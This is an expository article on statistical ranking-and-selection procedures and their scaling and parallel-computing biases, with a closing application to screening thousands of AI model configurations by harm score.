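# Large-scale and parallel ranking and selection over thousands of candidate configurations

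## Choosing the best of many candidates from noisy runs

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics for finding the best item on a finite list using only noisy measurements of each item. The items may be varieties of grain, drug treatments, stock-keeping policies for a warehouse or designs for a production line. "Best" usually means the largest true average. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) places the subject within simulation optimization, the search for good designs using random computer simulations, and also notes its use in agriculture and medicine. Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem as best-arm identification.

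Ranking and selection grew out of field trials and clinical studies in the 1950s. Statisticians routinely tested whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect, but rejecting equality did not show which one was best. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces the first procedures to the question of how to find the best one. Physical experiments took a long time, so experimenters worked in a few large batches. From the 1990s on, computer simulation produced observations quickly and one at a time, so experimenters could analyse them as they came in.

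### What a procedure can promise

The aim is to find which of k candidates has the largest true mean. Each run of candidate i yields one number, drawn from a distribution whose mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² are unknown. The theory usually assumes that results are independent and normally distributed, that runs of one candidate reveal nothing about another, and that the budget allows at least some runs of every candidate.

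Near-ties make this hard. Suppose a user wants the right answer with probability 95%, whatever the true means happen to be, and consider just two candidates, A and B. With an ordinary statistical test, the chance of choosing A changes smoothly as A's mean rises past B's. Just above the tie that chance would have to be at least 95%, and just below it at most 5%, and no smooth curve does both. (Fan, Hong and Nelson found a way round this in 2016 with a procedure that goes on sampling until the evidence is clear. An exact tie may keep it going for ever.)

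Robert Bechhofer, who published the first selection procedure in 1954, proposed that the user state a number δ, the smallest difference in means worth detecting. The procedure is required to select the best candidate only when its mean leads the others by at least δ. Statisticians call the band of width δ below the best mean the indifference zone. *Statistical Selection of the Best System* (Goldsman, Kim and Nelson, 2005) gives the example of a distribution centre that compares 25 inventory policies by expected profit. If managers consider differences of less than about $10,000 unimportant in practice, δ is $10,000.

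This idea leads to two guarantees that are easy to confuse. In both, α is the error rate the user will tolerate, often 0.05.

- Probability of correct selection (PCS): the procedure picks the single best candidate with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the best mean exceeds every other mean by at least δ.
- Probability of good selection (PGS): the procedure picks a candidate whose mean lies within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the means are.

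Suppose five candidates have true mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.62 (A), 0.61 (B), 0.50 (C), 0.45 (D) and 0.30 (E), and δ is 0.05. A leads B by only 0.01, so the condition in the PCS guarantee fails and the guarantee no longer restricts which candidate is chosen. A procedure could pick E half the time without violating it. The PGS guarantee still holds, and it requires choosing A or B at least 95% of the time. If B's score were 0.55 instead, A would lead by 0.07, only A would lie within δ of the best, and both guarantees would require choosing A at least 95% of the time.

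PGS is therefore the stronger guarantee, since any procedure that guarantees PGS also guarantees PCS. The converse can fail, and Hong and colleagues point to published counterexamples. *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) argues that PGS is the more justifiable goal, as does their tutorial from the same year, *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*.

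This matters more as the list grows, because longer lists tend to have more candidates close to the best. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (Ni, Henderson and colleagues, 2015) counts these near-ties in a test problem where every true mean can be calculated. The user divides a fixed total working speed among the three stations of a production line, and a fixed number of storage places between two of them. Mean throughput was within 0.1 of the best for 21 of 3,249 candidate designs, 43 of 57,624, and 97 of 1,016,127. Reversing the line leaves its throughput unchanged, so another design may well tie exactly with the best, in which case the PCS condition fails however small δ is.

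Luo, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Fully Sequential Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking-and-Selection Problems in Parallel Computing Environments*, tested their procedure on a version of the same problem with 21,660 designs. Two designs tied for the best throughput, 5.776, and four more were within δ = 0.01 of that value. They counted any of the six as a "correct selection", which amounts to good selection. The procedure picked one of the six in every trial, although its proof assumes that one design is clearly best.

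### Rinott's two-stage rule

Bechhofer's procedure covers the simplest case, in which all candidates have the same known variance σ². Each candidate receives n = 2h²σ²/δ² runs, rounded up, where the constant h depends on k and α, and the candidate with the largest sample mean is selected. Goldsman and colleagues describe the formula as essentially a power calculation, which finds how much data a test needs to detect a difference of δ. The formula makes n large enough for the hardest case, the slippage configuration, in which every other candidate is exactly δ worse than the best.

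In practice nobody knows the variances. Yosef Rinott's procedure of 1978 estimates them first:

1. Run every candidate n₀ times and compute its sample variance Sᵢ².
2. Give candidate i a total of Nᵢ = max{n₀, (hSᵢ/δ)²} runs, rounded up.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest mean over all its runs.

Rinott's h is larger than Bechhofer's constant would suggest, because it must also cover the risk that a first-stage variance came out too low. It solves the equation

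1 − α = ∫ [ ∫ Φ( h / √(ν(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(x) dx ]^(k−1) f(y) dy,

where both integrals run from 0 to infinity, ν = n₀ − 1, Φ is the normal distribution function and f is the density of a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. The equation is less forbidding than it looks. The Φ term bounds from below the chance that the best candidate finishes ahead of one rival when its lead is δ, given how far the two variance estimates strayed. The inner integral averages over the rival's estimate, the power k − 1 requires success against every rival, and the outer integral averages over the best candidate's own estimate. Users once looked h up in printed tables; a short program now finds it.

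As an example of the second step, suppose h = 3, δ = 0.05 and n₀ = 20. A candidate with a first-stage standard deviation of 0.1 needs (3 × 0.1/0.05)² = 36 runs in total, and one with a standard deviation of 0.2 needs 144. Halving δ would also quadruple the number of runs.

The formula does not use the first-stage means. If E from the list above scores 0.29 over its first 20 runs while A scores 0.60, E still receives its full 144 runs. This waste is tolerable with a handful of candidates, but with thousands, most of them probably hopeless, nearly the whole budget goes to candidates that the first-stage data would have ruled out. However, the rule is simple, needs only one comparison at the end, and has the stronger guarantee; Ni and colleagues base part of their own PGS proof on a 1995 theorem about Rinott-type sampling.

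### The Kim–Nelson rule

Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson published the main alternative, known as KN, in 2001. It also starts with n₀ runs of every candidate. Each later round adds one run per surviving candidate, compares all pairs of survivors, and eliminates any candidate that has fallen too far behind another. Eliminated candidates receive no more runs. The procedure ends when one survivor remains.

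"Too far behind" has an exact meaning. Let X̄ᵢ(r) be the mean of candidate i's first r runs, and let Sᵢⱼ² be the sample variance of the differences between i and j, run by run, over the first n₀ runs only. Candidate i goes out after round r if, for some survivor j,

X̄ᵢ(r) − X̄ⱼ(r) < −Wᵢⱼ(r), where Wᵢⱼ(r) = max{ 0, (δ/2r)(h²Sᵢⱼ²/δ² − r) }.

W is the tolerance, the lag that the rule still forgives. The constant in it is

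h² = (n₀ − 1) × [ (2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀−1)) − 1 ],

a different h from Rinott's, and one that a pocket calculator can handle.

For the five candidates above, with α = 0.05 and n₀ = 20, the fraction 2α/(k − 1) is 0.1/4 = 0.025. Raised to the power −2/19, this is about 1.474, so h² = 19 × 0.474, or about 9.02. If each candidate's runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the difference between two candidates is about 0.08. With δ = 0.05, the tolerance is then W(r) = 7.21/r − 0.025.

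After the first 20 runs, the tolerance for comparing D with A is 0.336, far wider than any likely gap between the two, so D stays. If D's sample mean trails A's by 0.158 after 39 runs, D still stays, because the tolerance has shrunk only to 0.160. One round later the tolerance is 0.155, so D is eliminated if the gap is still 0.158.

The tolerance reaches zero when r = h²Sᵢⱼ²/δ², which here is just over 288. From round 289, any candidate that lags at all is eliminated, so the procedure cannot run indefinitely even if two candidates tie. KN can therefore take up to 289 runs per candidate, compared with 144 in the Rinott example. Its advantage comes from eliminating candidates early. In the idealised case where every gap between sample means equals the true gap throughout, E would be eliminated after 21 runs, D after 37, C after 50 and B after 207. The five candidates would use 522 runs in total,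 against 720 under Rinott's rule. A and B would account for 414 of the 522, although the user had declared the difference between them too small to care about.

The procedure can wrongly eliminate the best candidate only if a comparison with one of its k − 1 rivals does so, and the constant h² limits the probability of that to α/(k − 1) for each rival, or 0.0125 in the example. The total probability of eliminating the best candidate is therefore at most α. Because the rule uses only differences between candidates, it also helps to give them all the same random inputs. Random effects shared by all candidates then cancel out, which lowers Sᵢⱼ² and leads to earlier eliminations.

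The argument depends on the best candidate leading by at least δ. Without that lead, a chain of individually acceptable eliminations could select a candidate outside the indifference zone. With means of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.54 and δ still at 0.05, the second candidate might eliminate the first, and the third might then eliminate the second. Each step loses only 0.04, which the user would accept, but the winner would be 0.08 below the best. KN's proof does not rule this out, and Ni and colleagues give its dependence on a clear leader as the key difference between the KN family and their own way of eliminating candidates.

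### From twenty candidates to a million

For decades, people used these procedures on short lists of candidates. Luo and colleagues, citing a 2006 survey by Kim and Nelson, report that users typically applied Rinott's rule to fewer than 20 candidates and that KN was considered useful for fewer than 500. A combined method from 2001, which eliminates weak candidates once after the first stage and then applies Rinott's rule to the rest, was meant for large problems, but the largest test in its original paper also had 500 candidates. Ni and colleagues put the limits at about 100 candidates before elimination came into use and about 500 after. These limits are rules of thumb about what was practical, and both formulas still work above 500 candidates.

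People with longer lists used search algorithms, which run only some of the candidates and move towards promising ones. Many of these algorithms are proven to find the best candidate as the computing effort goes to infinity. But Luo and colleagues observe that when users stop the search after a finite effort, there is often no statistical guarantee on the result.

Parallel computing made much larger problems feasible. Luo and colleagues treated their 21,660 production-line designs as a plain selection problem on a server with 48 processor cores, using a relative of KN that eliminates candidates while runs are still in progress. Ni and colleagues then handled 1,016,127 designs, about two thousand times the old limit for KN, by spreading both the runs and the comparisons across 1,024 cores. This also depended on very short runs. One of their tests on the million designs took about 320 million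 runs, which averaged roughly a third of a millisecond of simulation time each.

### Lists of AI configurations

Long lists of candidates usually come from combining options. Hong and colleagues give the example of a scheduling problem with three components and 50 options for each, which makes 125,000 candidates.

Evaluating AI systems generates lists in the same way. A language model's behavior depends on the prompt, on settings such as which tools it may use, and on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An evaluator with 10 models, 30 prompts, 8 scaffolds and 5 tool settings has 10 × 30 × 8 × 5 = 12,000 configurations. Each configuration is a candidate, and a single attempt at a task is a run. Runs are noisy because the same configuration can behave differently on a second attempt.

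In risk screening, the evaluator gives every run a harm score, higher for more dangerous behaviour, and the "best" candidate is the configuration with the highest mean score. The mathematics is the same, and δ becomes the smallest difference in harm that would change a decision. Near-ties are likely here too, since two of the 30 prompts may differ by little more than a phrase. If so, the PCS guarantee would often not apply, and PGS is the better guarantee to use.

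We can only infer how well the procedures would do on such a list, because operations researchers tested them on simulated production lines and artificial normal data, and AI runs differ from both. A harm score, for example, is often just a yes or no, which is far from normally distributed. The usual remedy is to average runs in batches and treat each average as one observation. Ni and colleagues advise batches of 30 or more. The extra runs take almost no time when each lasts a fraction of a millisecond, but they take a lot of time and computation when each is an AI agent working through a long task.

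Even without batching, a long list of candidates increases the computation KN needs. With 12,000 configurations and 20 first-stage runs of each, KN must complete 240,000 runs before it can eliminate any configuration. Its first round of comparisons then covers about 72 million pairs. The constant h² rises from 9.02 for five candidates to about 46.

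## How the number of runs grows with the number of candidates

KN's constant h² rises with the number of candidates because each added candidate might eliminate the best one by chance. To hold the overall risk at 5%, each comparison has to be more reliable, which takes more runs. A longer list therefore increases the total number of runs mainly because there are more candidates to run, and to a much smaller extent because each candidate may need more runs.

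### Dividing the error among the comparisons

KN allows each of the best candidate's k − 1 rivals a chance of at most α/(k − 1) of wrongly eliminating it. This division rests on the Bonferroni inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(best eliminated) ≤ P(rival 1 eliminates it) + … + P(rival k − 1 eliminates it).

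The terms on the right then add up to at most α. The inequality does not require the events to be independent, which is useful because all k − 1 comparisons share the best candidate's runs. Zhong and Hong (2022) describe this division of α among the comparisons as the common framework of the older staged procedures and of sequential ones such as KN in *Knockout-Tournament Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*. With α = 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, each comparison can have an error probability of only about 1 in 200,000.

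To turn that allowance into a number of runs, we assume for now that every candidate has the same known variance σ². After r runs of each candidate, KN adds up the r differences between the best and one rival. It keeps both candidates while this sum stays between two boundaries, which narrow until they meet at zero, forming a triangle on its side. If the rival is exactly δ worse, the sum rises on average, but noise may still push it below the lower boundary, in which case KN eliminates the best.

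Luo and colleagues take the probability of that mistake from a 1974 result by Václav Fabian. For an idealised, continuous version of the sum, it is ½e^(−a), where a sets the size of the triangle. Setting ½e^(−a) equal to α/(k − 1) and solving gives

a = ln((k − 1)/(2α)).

The triangle closes after

N = 4aσ²/δ²

runs of each candidate. From then on, any lag at all leads to elimination, so N is the most runs that a candidate can need. (If the variances differ, 4σ² becomes twice the sum of the two candidates' variances.) The factor 2 inside the logarithm was itself an improvement. Hong and colleagues note that KN replaced the bound in Edward Paulson's sequential procedure of 1964 with Fabian's tighter one. For a triangle of the same shape, this takes ln 2, or about 0.69, off a.

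The table applies the formulas with α = 0.05, σ = 1 and δ = 0.25.

| Candidates (k) | Error allowed per comparison | a | Most runs per candidate | Most runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,980 | 6.90 | 442 | 44,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,980 | 9.21 | 589 | 589,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 11.51 | 737 | 7.4 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 13.82 | 884 | 88 million |

The total rises about 2,000-fold from the first row to the last. The list becomes 1,000 times longer, which multiplies the total by 1,000. The error level also becomes 1,000 times stricter, but this only doubles the total, because the probability of a mistake falls exponentially as a grows. Making the list ten times longer adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to a, which here means 147 more runs per candidate, whether the list grows from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

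The maximum number of runs per candidate depends far more on δ than on the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, halving δ from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the maximum to about 1,766, twice the maximum for 100,000 candidates at δ = 0.25. Raising the guarantee from 95% to 99% has a much smaller effect, increasing the maximum from 589 to 692 with 1,000 candidates.

### The price of estimating the variance

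These figures assume that the user knows σ. KN has to estimate it from the first n₀ runs, and an estimate that is too low makes the triangle too small. This risk is modest with a short list, but with a long one each comparison must hold its chance of error to one in many thousands, so the procedure must guard against very unlucky variance estimates as well as unlucky means. KN's formula for h² includes this protection. The figures below give KN's maximum of h²Sᵢⱼ²/δ² runs per candidate when the estimated variance of the difference between two candidates equals its true value of 2.

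| Candidates (k) | Variance known | Estimated from 50 runs | Estimated from 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 442 | 510 | 724 |
| 1,000 | 589 | 715 | 1,159 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 941 | 1,748 |
| 100,000 | 884 | 1,188 | 2,549 |

With n₀ = 16 first-stage runs, having to estimate the variances increases the number of runs by 64% at 100 candidates and almost triples it at 100,000. Zhong and Hong point out that, for k candidates, KN's end point grows like log k when the variances are known but like k^(2/(n₀−1)) when the procedure estimates them. For n₀ = 16 the exponent is only 2/15, or about 0.13, but any positive power of k eventually overtakes log k.

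A larger first stage reduces the exponent, and as n₀ increases, h² approaches 2a and the formula approaches the known-variance one. But a larger first stage also uses more runs on poor candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a first stage of 50 runs each takes 500,000 runs in total, compared with 160,000 for a first stage of 16 runs each.

Zhong and Hong prove that the constant in Rinott's rule has an upper bound that grows with k at the same rate as KN's. Luo and colleagues plotted the expected total number of runs for both procedures, along with KN's maximum, for up to 10,000 candidates in the slippage configuration, with σ = 1, δ = 0.25 and 16 first-stage runs. KN's maximum is the highest, reaching about 17.5 million runs at 10,000 candidates, followed by Rinott's expected total and then KN's expected total.

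They also translated Rinott's curve into computing power. Suppose one processor can handle 500 candidates in the time available. If the computing time per candidate stayed constant, 100 such processors could handle 50,000. Because it rises with the number of candidates, they put the figure at 30,000 or more. Parallel hardware is still worthwhile, since most of the computing power goes into handling more candidates.

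### Why the total cannot grow more slowly than k

The number of runs has to grow with the number of candidates, because a procedure cannot reliably select the best candidate if it leaves many untested. Suppose it tests only half of 10,000 candidates, and nothing known beforehand distinguishes them. Half the time, the best candidate is untested, and the procedure can only guess which one it is, with at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. Its probability of correct selection therefore cannot be much above 50%, however many runs it gives the candidates it tests.

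Zhong and Hong formalize this reasoning by proving that any procedure that finds the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α needs an expected total number of runs that grows at least in proportion to k. If the expected total were below (1 − α)²k/8, the procedure would usually leave most candidates untested, and its chance of finding the best, either by running it or by guessing, would be less than 1 − α. For α = 0.05, this minimum is about 0.11 runs per candidate, which is far too low to use for planning but still rules out any slower growth, such as √k.

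The theorem covers procedures with or without an indifference zone and allows candidates to share random inputs. It assumes that all candidates not yet run are equally likely to be picked when the procedure runs one of them, and equally likely to be selected when it chooses a winner from among them. These assumptions mean that runs of the tested candidates give no information about the rest. A user who knows that similar candidates perform similarly can use a procedure that violates them, and may then need to test only some of the candidates.

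The bound motivates calling a procedure with a PCS guarantee rate-optimal if its expected total number of runs is at most some constant times k. This keeps the expected number of runs per candidate bounded as k grows, but the constant may be large, so a rate-optimal procedure can still require many runs.

For procedures with a fixed budget, the usual definition is weaker. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (Li, Fan and Hong, 2023) calls such a procedure sample-optimal if, for some constant c, a budget of ck runs keeps the probability of correct selection from shrinking to zero as k increases. That probability can be far below 95%. In one of the paper's tests, with an average of 100 runs per candidate, greedy sampling met the definition even though its probability of correct selection settled at about 25%.

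### Where the extra logarithm comes from

KN does not meet the standard because its total number of runs can grow like k log k, even when the variances are known. Each of the k candidates may need a number of runs proportional to KN's constant a, which grows like log k. Li and colleagues give the same order of growth for OCBA (optimal computing budget allocation), the best-known method for dividing a fixed budget.

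The Bonferroni inequality is somewhat wasteful because it adds up probabilities as if no two mistakes ever happened together, but a sharper inequality would not remove the logarithm. Suppose every candidate receives n runs, and every rival is exactly δ worse than the best. Each sample mean misses its true value by roughly σ/√n, but the largest overestimate among the k − 1 rivals is about σ√(2 ln k / n). Keeping this overestimate below δ requires n to be at least about 2σ² ln k / δ². The logarithm therefore arises because the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of rivals.

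Uneven allocation does not help either, if the user fixes it in advance. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 result that methods which compute or approximate the best fixed division of a budget also need at least order k log k runs in total for k candidates. A procedure can avoid the logarithm by changing which candidates it compares with each other, or by giving extra runs only to candidates whose results look good. A knockout tournament changes the comparisons, so the best of 100,000 candidates has to beat at most 17 opponents instead of 99,999.

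It is less clear how much this matters at realistic sizes. Zhong and Hong compared KN with their tournament in the slippage configuration, with known variances, σ = 1 and δ = 0.1. The tournament's runs per candidate stayed constant as the list grew, whereas KN's kept rising. Yet KN used fewer runs in total on lists of up to 10,000 candidates, and the tournament used fewer only at 100,000. Li and colleagues, however, warn that procedures with k log k growth may perform poorly with only a few thousand candidates. Their example is OCBA, whose probability of correct selection fell towards zero as the list grew to 4,096 candidates at 100 runs each. The two results are compatible because KN keeps running until it meets its guarantee, so it needs more runs for a longer list, while a method with a fixed number of runs per candidate loses accuracy.

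### How the spread of true means changes the cost

N is a ceiling, and most candidates never reach it. Under KN's rule, the lag that a candidate may have after r runs is (δ/2)(N/r − 1). Consider a candidate whose true mean is mδ below the best, and suppose for simplicity that its sample mean trails by exactly that amount throughout. It goes out when mδ equals the tolerance, which happens after

r = N/(2m + 1)

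runs, or at the end of the first stage if that comes later. A candidate δ behind the best uses a third of the maximum, one 4δ behind uses a ninth, and one 20δ behind uses a forty-first.

The slippage configuration puts every rival at m = 1, so the formula predicts an average of about N/3. Luo and colleagues' simulations come close to this. With 1,000 candidates, σ = 1, δ = 0.25 and 16 first-stage runs, a parallel version of KN that makes exactly the same comparisons used about 353 runs per candidate, or 30% of its maximum of 1,159. A second procedure, which keeps updating its variance estimates as runs come in, used 179 per candidate, about 30% of the known-variance maximum of 589. The first procedure picked the best candidate in at least 99.6% of trials and the second in about 98%. The target was 95%, so both used more runs than they needed to meet it.

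Even in this hard case, elimination saves about two thirds of the maximum number of runs. The number of runs still grows like k log k, because elimination only reduces it by a constant factor.

Practical lists are usually easier. Luo and colleagues expect the number of clearly inferior candidates to grow much faster than the number of good ones as a list gets longer, and they based a second test case on this. In this grouped-means configuration, 10% of the candidates are δ worse than the best, 20% are 2δ worse, 30% are 3δ worse and 40% are 4δ worse. To make the problem harder, they gave the weaker candidates noisier runs. With δ = 0.5 and 48 simulated processors, the total number of runs rose almost linearly as the list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates. At 10,000 candidates, the total was at most about 500,000, or about 50 runs per candidate.

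The test is good evidence that a spread of true means keeps the number of runs manageable for long lists, but its nearly straight line cannot show that the growth is linear. The groups keep the same shares at every list length, so each candidate's expected number of runs is still proportional to a. With these variances, the formula N/(2m + 1) predicts about 39 runs per candidate at 1,000 candidates and 49 at 10,000. The total would then grow 12.5-fold while the list grows tenfold, and on a graph that curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

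### When near-best candidates multiply

The number of runs a candidate needs depends strongly on its distance from the best, so the total depends on which candidates the user adds. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates with known variance, σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, which makes the maximum number of runs per candidate, N, 737. If 100 of them are practically tied at the top and the rest are 4δ behind, the weak ones need about 82 runs each and the tied ones at most 737, for a total of at most 0.9 million. If 5,000 are tied instead, the upper bound rises to 4.1 million. The actual totals would be lower, because random variation in the results eliminates many tied candidates before they reach the maximum.

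The way the list grows determines which case applies. The production-line problem from the previous section is close to the favourable case, because the number of near-best designs grew less than fivefold between the shortest and longest lists, while the total number of designs grew about 310-fold. Li and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the candidates are points on a grid over a fixed region. A finer grid puts more points close to the optimum, so the number of good candidates grows in proportion to k. If the region also expands as the grid becomes finer, the number of good candidates grows more slowly, for example in proportion to √k.

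A list of AI configurations could grow either way. Adding paraphrases of the same prompts is like refining the grid, because it may add near-copies of the riskiest configuration in proportion to the rest of the list. Adding models or tools that mostly behave differently is more like extending the production-line problem. These are analogies to simulation studies, so the share of near-ties on a real list would have to be measured.

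With many near-best candidates, the PCS condition usually fails and the aim becomes good selection. A procedure that guarantees PGS without knowing what share of the candidates is good is still bound by the linear minimum, because the guarantee has to hold whatever the true means are, including when only one candidate is good. A user who knew that share in advance could ignore most of the list. For example, if 5% of all candidates are good, meaning within δ of the best, a random draw of 59 contains at least one of them with probability 95%, whether the full list has 1,000 candidates or a million.

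Having more good candidates does not always help. Li and colleagues tested a version of greedy sampling with a budget proportional to k. When the number of good candidates grew like √k, the probability of good selection rose towards 1, as expected. When it grew in proportion to k, this improvement disappeared. A likely explanation is that, with so many candidates near the top, the budget runs out while the current leader is still ahead because of a few lucky runs and may not be a good candidate.

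## Why results from parallel runs can be biased

The run counts so far are based on the assumption that results are independent draws and that the procedure uses them in a fixed order. This is easy to arrange on one processor, but when many processors share the work, short runs finish before long ones, so the first results to arrive may not be representative.

### Runs as customers in a queue

Luo and colleagues compare the runs to customers in a queue and the processors to servers. The procedure first puts the runs in a fixed order, for example by cycling through the candidates one run at a time. With m processors, the first m runs start at once, and each processor that becomes free takes the next run in the queue. When the procedure eliminates a candidate, it removes that candidate's waiting runs from the queue.

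Runs on one processor finish in the order they started, but on several processors a short run can finish before a longer one that started earlier. Suppose candidates A, B and C start together on three processors and take 9, 2 and 4 minutes. B's processor is free after 2 minutes and starts a second run of A. This run takes 3 minutes, so it finishes at minute 5, before the first run of A finishes at minute 9.

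Candidates therefore have different numbers of results at any given moment. KN needs the same number of runs from every survivor, but A may have 30 results when B has 40 and C has 20. Cutting all three back to 20 would ignore a third of the data. Luo and colleagues simulated four candidates on eight processors, with average run times of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The ratio of each candidate's finished runs to the number of rounds sent out varied at random, but it approached 1 as the rounds added up, because the two numbers never differ by more than the number of processors.

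Unequal numbers of results are manageable, since some comparison rules allow them. If the results that arrive early differ systematically from those that arrive late, that is a bigger problem.

### When the score depends on the run time

In some simulations, larger outputs take longer to compute. *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing* (Zhang and Chen, 2017) gives the example of estimating how long a queue takes to overflow, where the simulation runs until the overflow happens.

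Philip Heidelberger analysed an extreme case in 1988. There is one candidate, m processors all run it, and each run's score equals its run time, which follows an exponential distribution with mean μ. The first result to arrive is the shortest of m runs, so its expected value is only μ/m. Luo and colleagues derive the expected mean of the first n results:

μ × { 1 − ((m − 1)/n) × [1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ] }.

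For m = 100 and n = 10, the term in square brackets is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.0956. Multiplying it by 99/10 gives 0.947, and subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.053. The mean of the first ten results is therefore, on average, about 5% of the true mean. These ten results arrive within about 0.1μ, so they can't include any run longer than that.

The bias shrinks as results accumulate. With 100 processors, the expected mean is 37% of μ after 100 results, 90% after 1,000 and 99% after 10,000. With a single processor, m − 1 is zero, so there is no bias.

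The example is extreme because all 100 processors work on the same candidate. If the processors instead cycle through 12,000 candidates, two runs of the same candidate are rarely in progress together, so they seldom finish out of order. The risk increases late in a procedure, when the few remaining candidates use all the processors, or when a user starts all the runs of one candidate at once.

### Stopping at a fixed time

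A user with a deadline might run every processor until time t and then average the finished results. On one processor, this causes little bias if t is long enough. Glynn and Heidelberger (1990) found in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Monte Carlo Simulations* that the bias shrinks faster than 1/t. In *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint*, Glynn and Heidelberger (1991) found that if t stays fixed while the number of processors grows, the average typically converges to a wrong value, with an error of order 1/t.

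Zhang and Chen identify two causes of bias. The first is truncation, because a run longer than t cannot appear in the data. The second is mixing the results of different processors. A processor that happens to get short runs finishes more of them, so it contributes more results to the average.

In the exponential example, if t is five times the mean run time, the estimate of μ is about 3% too low on one processor, provided that it finishes at least one run, and about 20% too low on a very large number of processors. If t is twenty times the mean run time, the error is negligible on one processor but still 5% on a very large number.

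Most of this error goes away if the user first averages the results on each processor and then gives every processor equal weight. When t is five mean run times, the error falls from 20% to about 4%, however many processors there are. Glynn and Heidelberger remove the rest by letting any processor that has not finished a run complete its first one. In the example, fewer than 1 in 100 processors would need the extra time.

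They also prove that an estimate can't be right for every distribution of scores and run times unless some work continues past the deadline t. Suppose that some of a candidate's runs last longer than t, and that a second candidate is identical except that each of those long runs scores one point more. The two candidates have different true means, but everything the user can observe by time t is the same for both. No formula based on that data can give the right answer for both, even with an unlimited number of processors.

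A user can avoid this problem only by assuming something about the missing runs. Zhang and Chen treat unfinished runs as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study. They use the fact that the final value must exceed the value observed so far. Their basic method needs a known formula that links run time to score. Such a formula may exist for a simulated queue, but an evaluator of AI agents is unlikely to have one.

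### Dependence created by eliminations

Eliminations can cause problems even when run times are constant and unrelated to the scores. Luo and colleagues show this with three candidates on two processors. Each run of candidate 1 takes two time units, and each run of candidates 2 and 3 takes one. While one processor runs candidate 1, the other runs candidates 2 and 3 once each, so all three have the same number of results at the end of each round.

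Suppose the procedure eliminates candidate 2 after n rounds. The processors then start on candidates 1 and 3 together. One time unit later, when the next comparison is due, candidate 3 has n + 1 results and candidate 1 still has n. If candidate 2 had survived, candidates 1 and 3 would both have had n + 1 results at the next comparison.

The number of results for candidates 1 and 3 therefore depends on whether candidate 2 survived, which depends on the scores of all three. Many selection procedures rely on a 1945 result by Charles Stein under which a candidate's sample mean is independent of its sample size, and here that independence fails. This problem does not arise on one processor, because eliminating a candidate leaves the order of the other results unchanged.

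The scores here are still unbiased, because the mean of any fixed number of runs is correct on average. But the proof that the procedure keeps its error rate below α no longer holds. The example does not show how much the error rate would rise in practice.

### Using results in the order the runs started

Ni and colleagues distinguish between completing a fixed number of parallel runs in a random time and completing a random number in a fixed time. They use only the first method because the theory behind elimination requires independent results from the right distribution.

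The user must decide in advance which runs will count, not just how many. Heidelberger's example uses exactly ten results and is still badly biased, because they are the first ten to finish. The mean of the first ten to start is correct on average, but the user has to wait for the slowest of them. In the example this takes about 2.9μ on average, compared with 0.1μ for the first ten to finish.

In practice, one processor, the master, coordinates the others, which are called workers. Ni and colleagues' procedure keeps the results in order as follows:

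1. Before a batch of runs starts, the master fixes its size and gives it a number.
2. The worker returns the batch's results together with that number.
3. The master puts the results in the place that the number indicates, whenever they arrive.
4. Comparisons use the batches in numerical order.

If batches 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a candidate are back but batch 3 is not, the procedure can use only batches 1 and 2. Meanwhile, the workers can continue with later batches, and the master stores the results. Luo and colleagues apply the same idea to KN and call it vector-filling, which preserves KN's original guarantee. They also offer a procedure that uses results as they arrive, but its guarantee is only asymptotic, proved in the limit where δ shrinks towards zero and the number of runs grows.

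Another way to keep each candidate's results in order is to let only one worker at a time run that candidate. Pei, Nelson and Hunter (2020) do this in a procedure for very long lists of candidates, described in *Evaluation of bi-PASS for Parallel Simulation Optimization*. Some candidates can still complete more batches than others, although the existing proofs assume that all have completed the same number. To limit the gap, the master moves a candidate to the front of the queue if it falls two or more batches behind any other.

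Measuring run times can also introduce bias. Ni and colleagues' procedure has an optional first stage that runs every candidate a few times to time the runs. The master uses these times to divide the work and set batch sizes, giving larger batches to candidates with short runs. It then discards the scores from this stage.

Suppose that long runs tend to score high. If a candidate's timing runs happen to be short, its early scores are too low, but its larger batches add many new results that correct them. If the timing runs happen to be long, the early scores are too high, and the smaller batches correct them less. Keeping the timing runs would therefore bias the final mean upwards. The procedure does keep the runs it uses to estimate variances, because the sample mean and sample variance of normal data are independent.

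AI agents take a long time to run, so discarding the timing runs would waste a lot of computing time. An evaluator could skip this stage and use the same batch size for every configuration, but this would divide the work less efficiently.

### When harmful runs take longer

An AI agent's run time often depends on what it does. It may refuse a harmful request within seconds but take an hour to carry one out. In that case, scoring only the runs that have finished understates the risk and can rank configurations in the wrong order.

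Consider two configurations, F and G, where a run scores 1 if the agent completes a harmful task and 0 otherwise. In 80% of its runs, F stops after five minutes without doing harm. In the other 20%, it works for an hour and completes the task. G always finishes in five minutes and does harm in 10% of its runs. The true harm scores are 0.20 for F and 0.10 for G.

An evaluator gives each configuration 1,000 processors, starts a new run whenever one ends, and averages the finished runs just after one hour. By then each of F's processors has finished, on average, about 3.7 harmless runs and 0.2 harmful ones. F scores about 0.05 and G about 0.10, so G looks riskier. After half an hour, F would have scored exactly zero.

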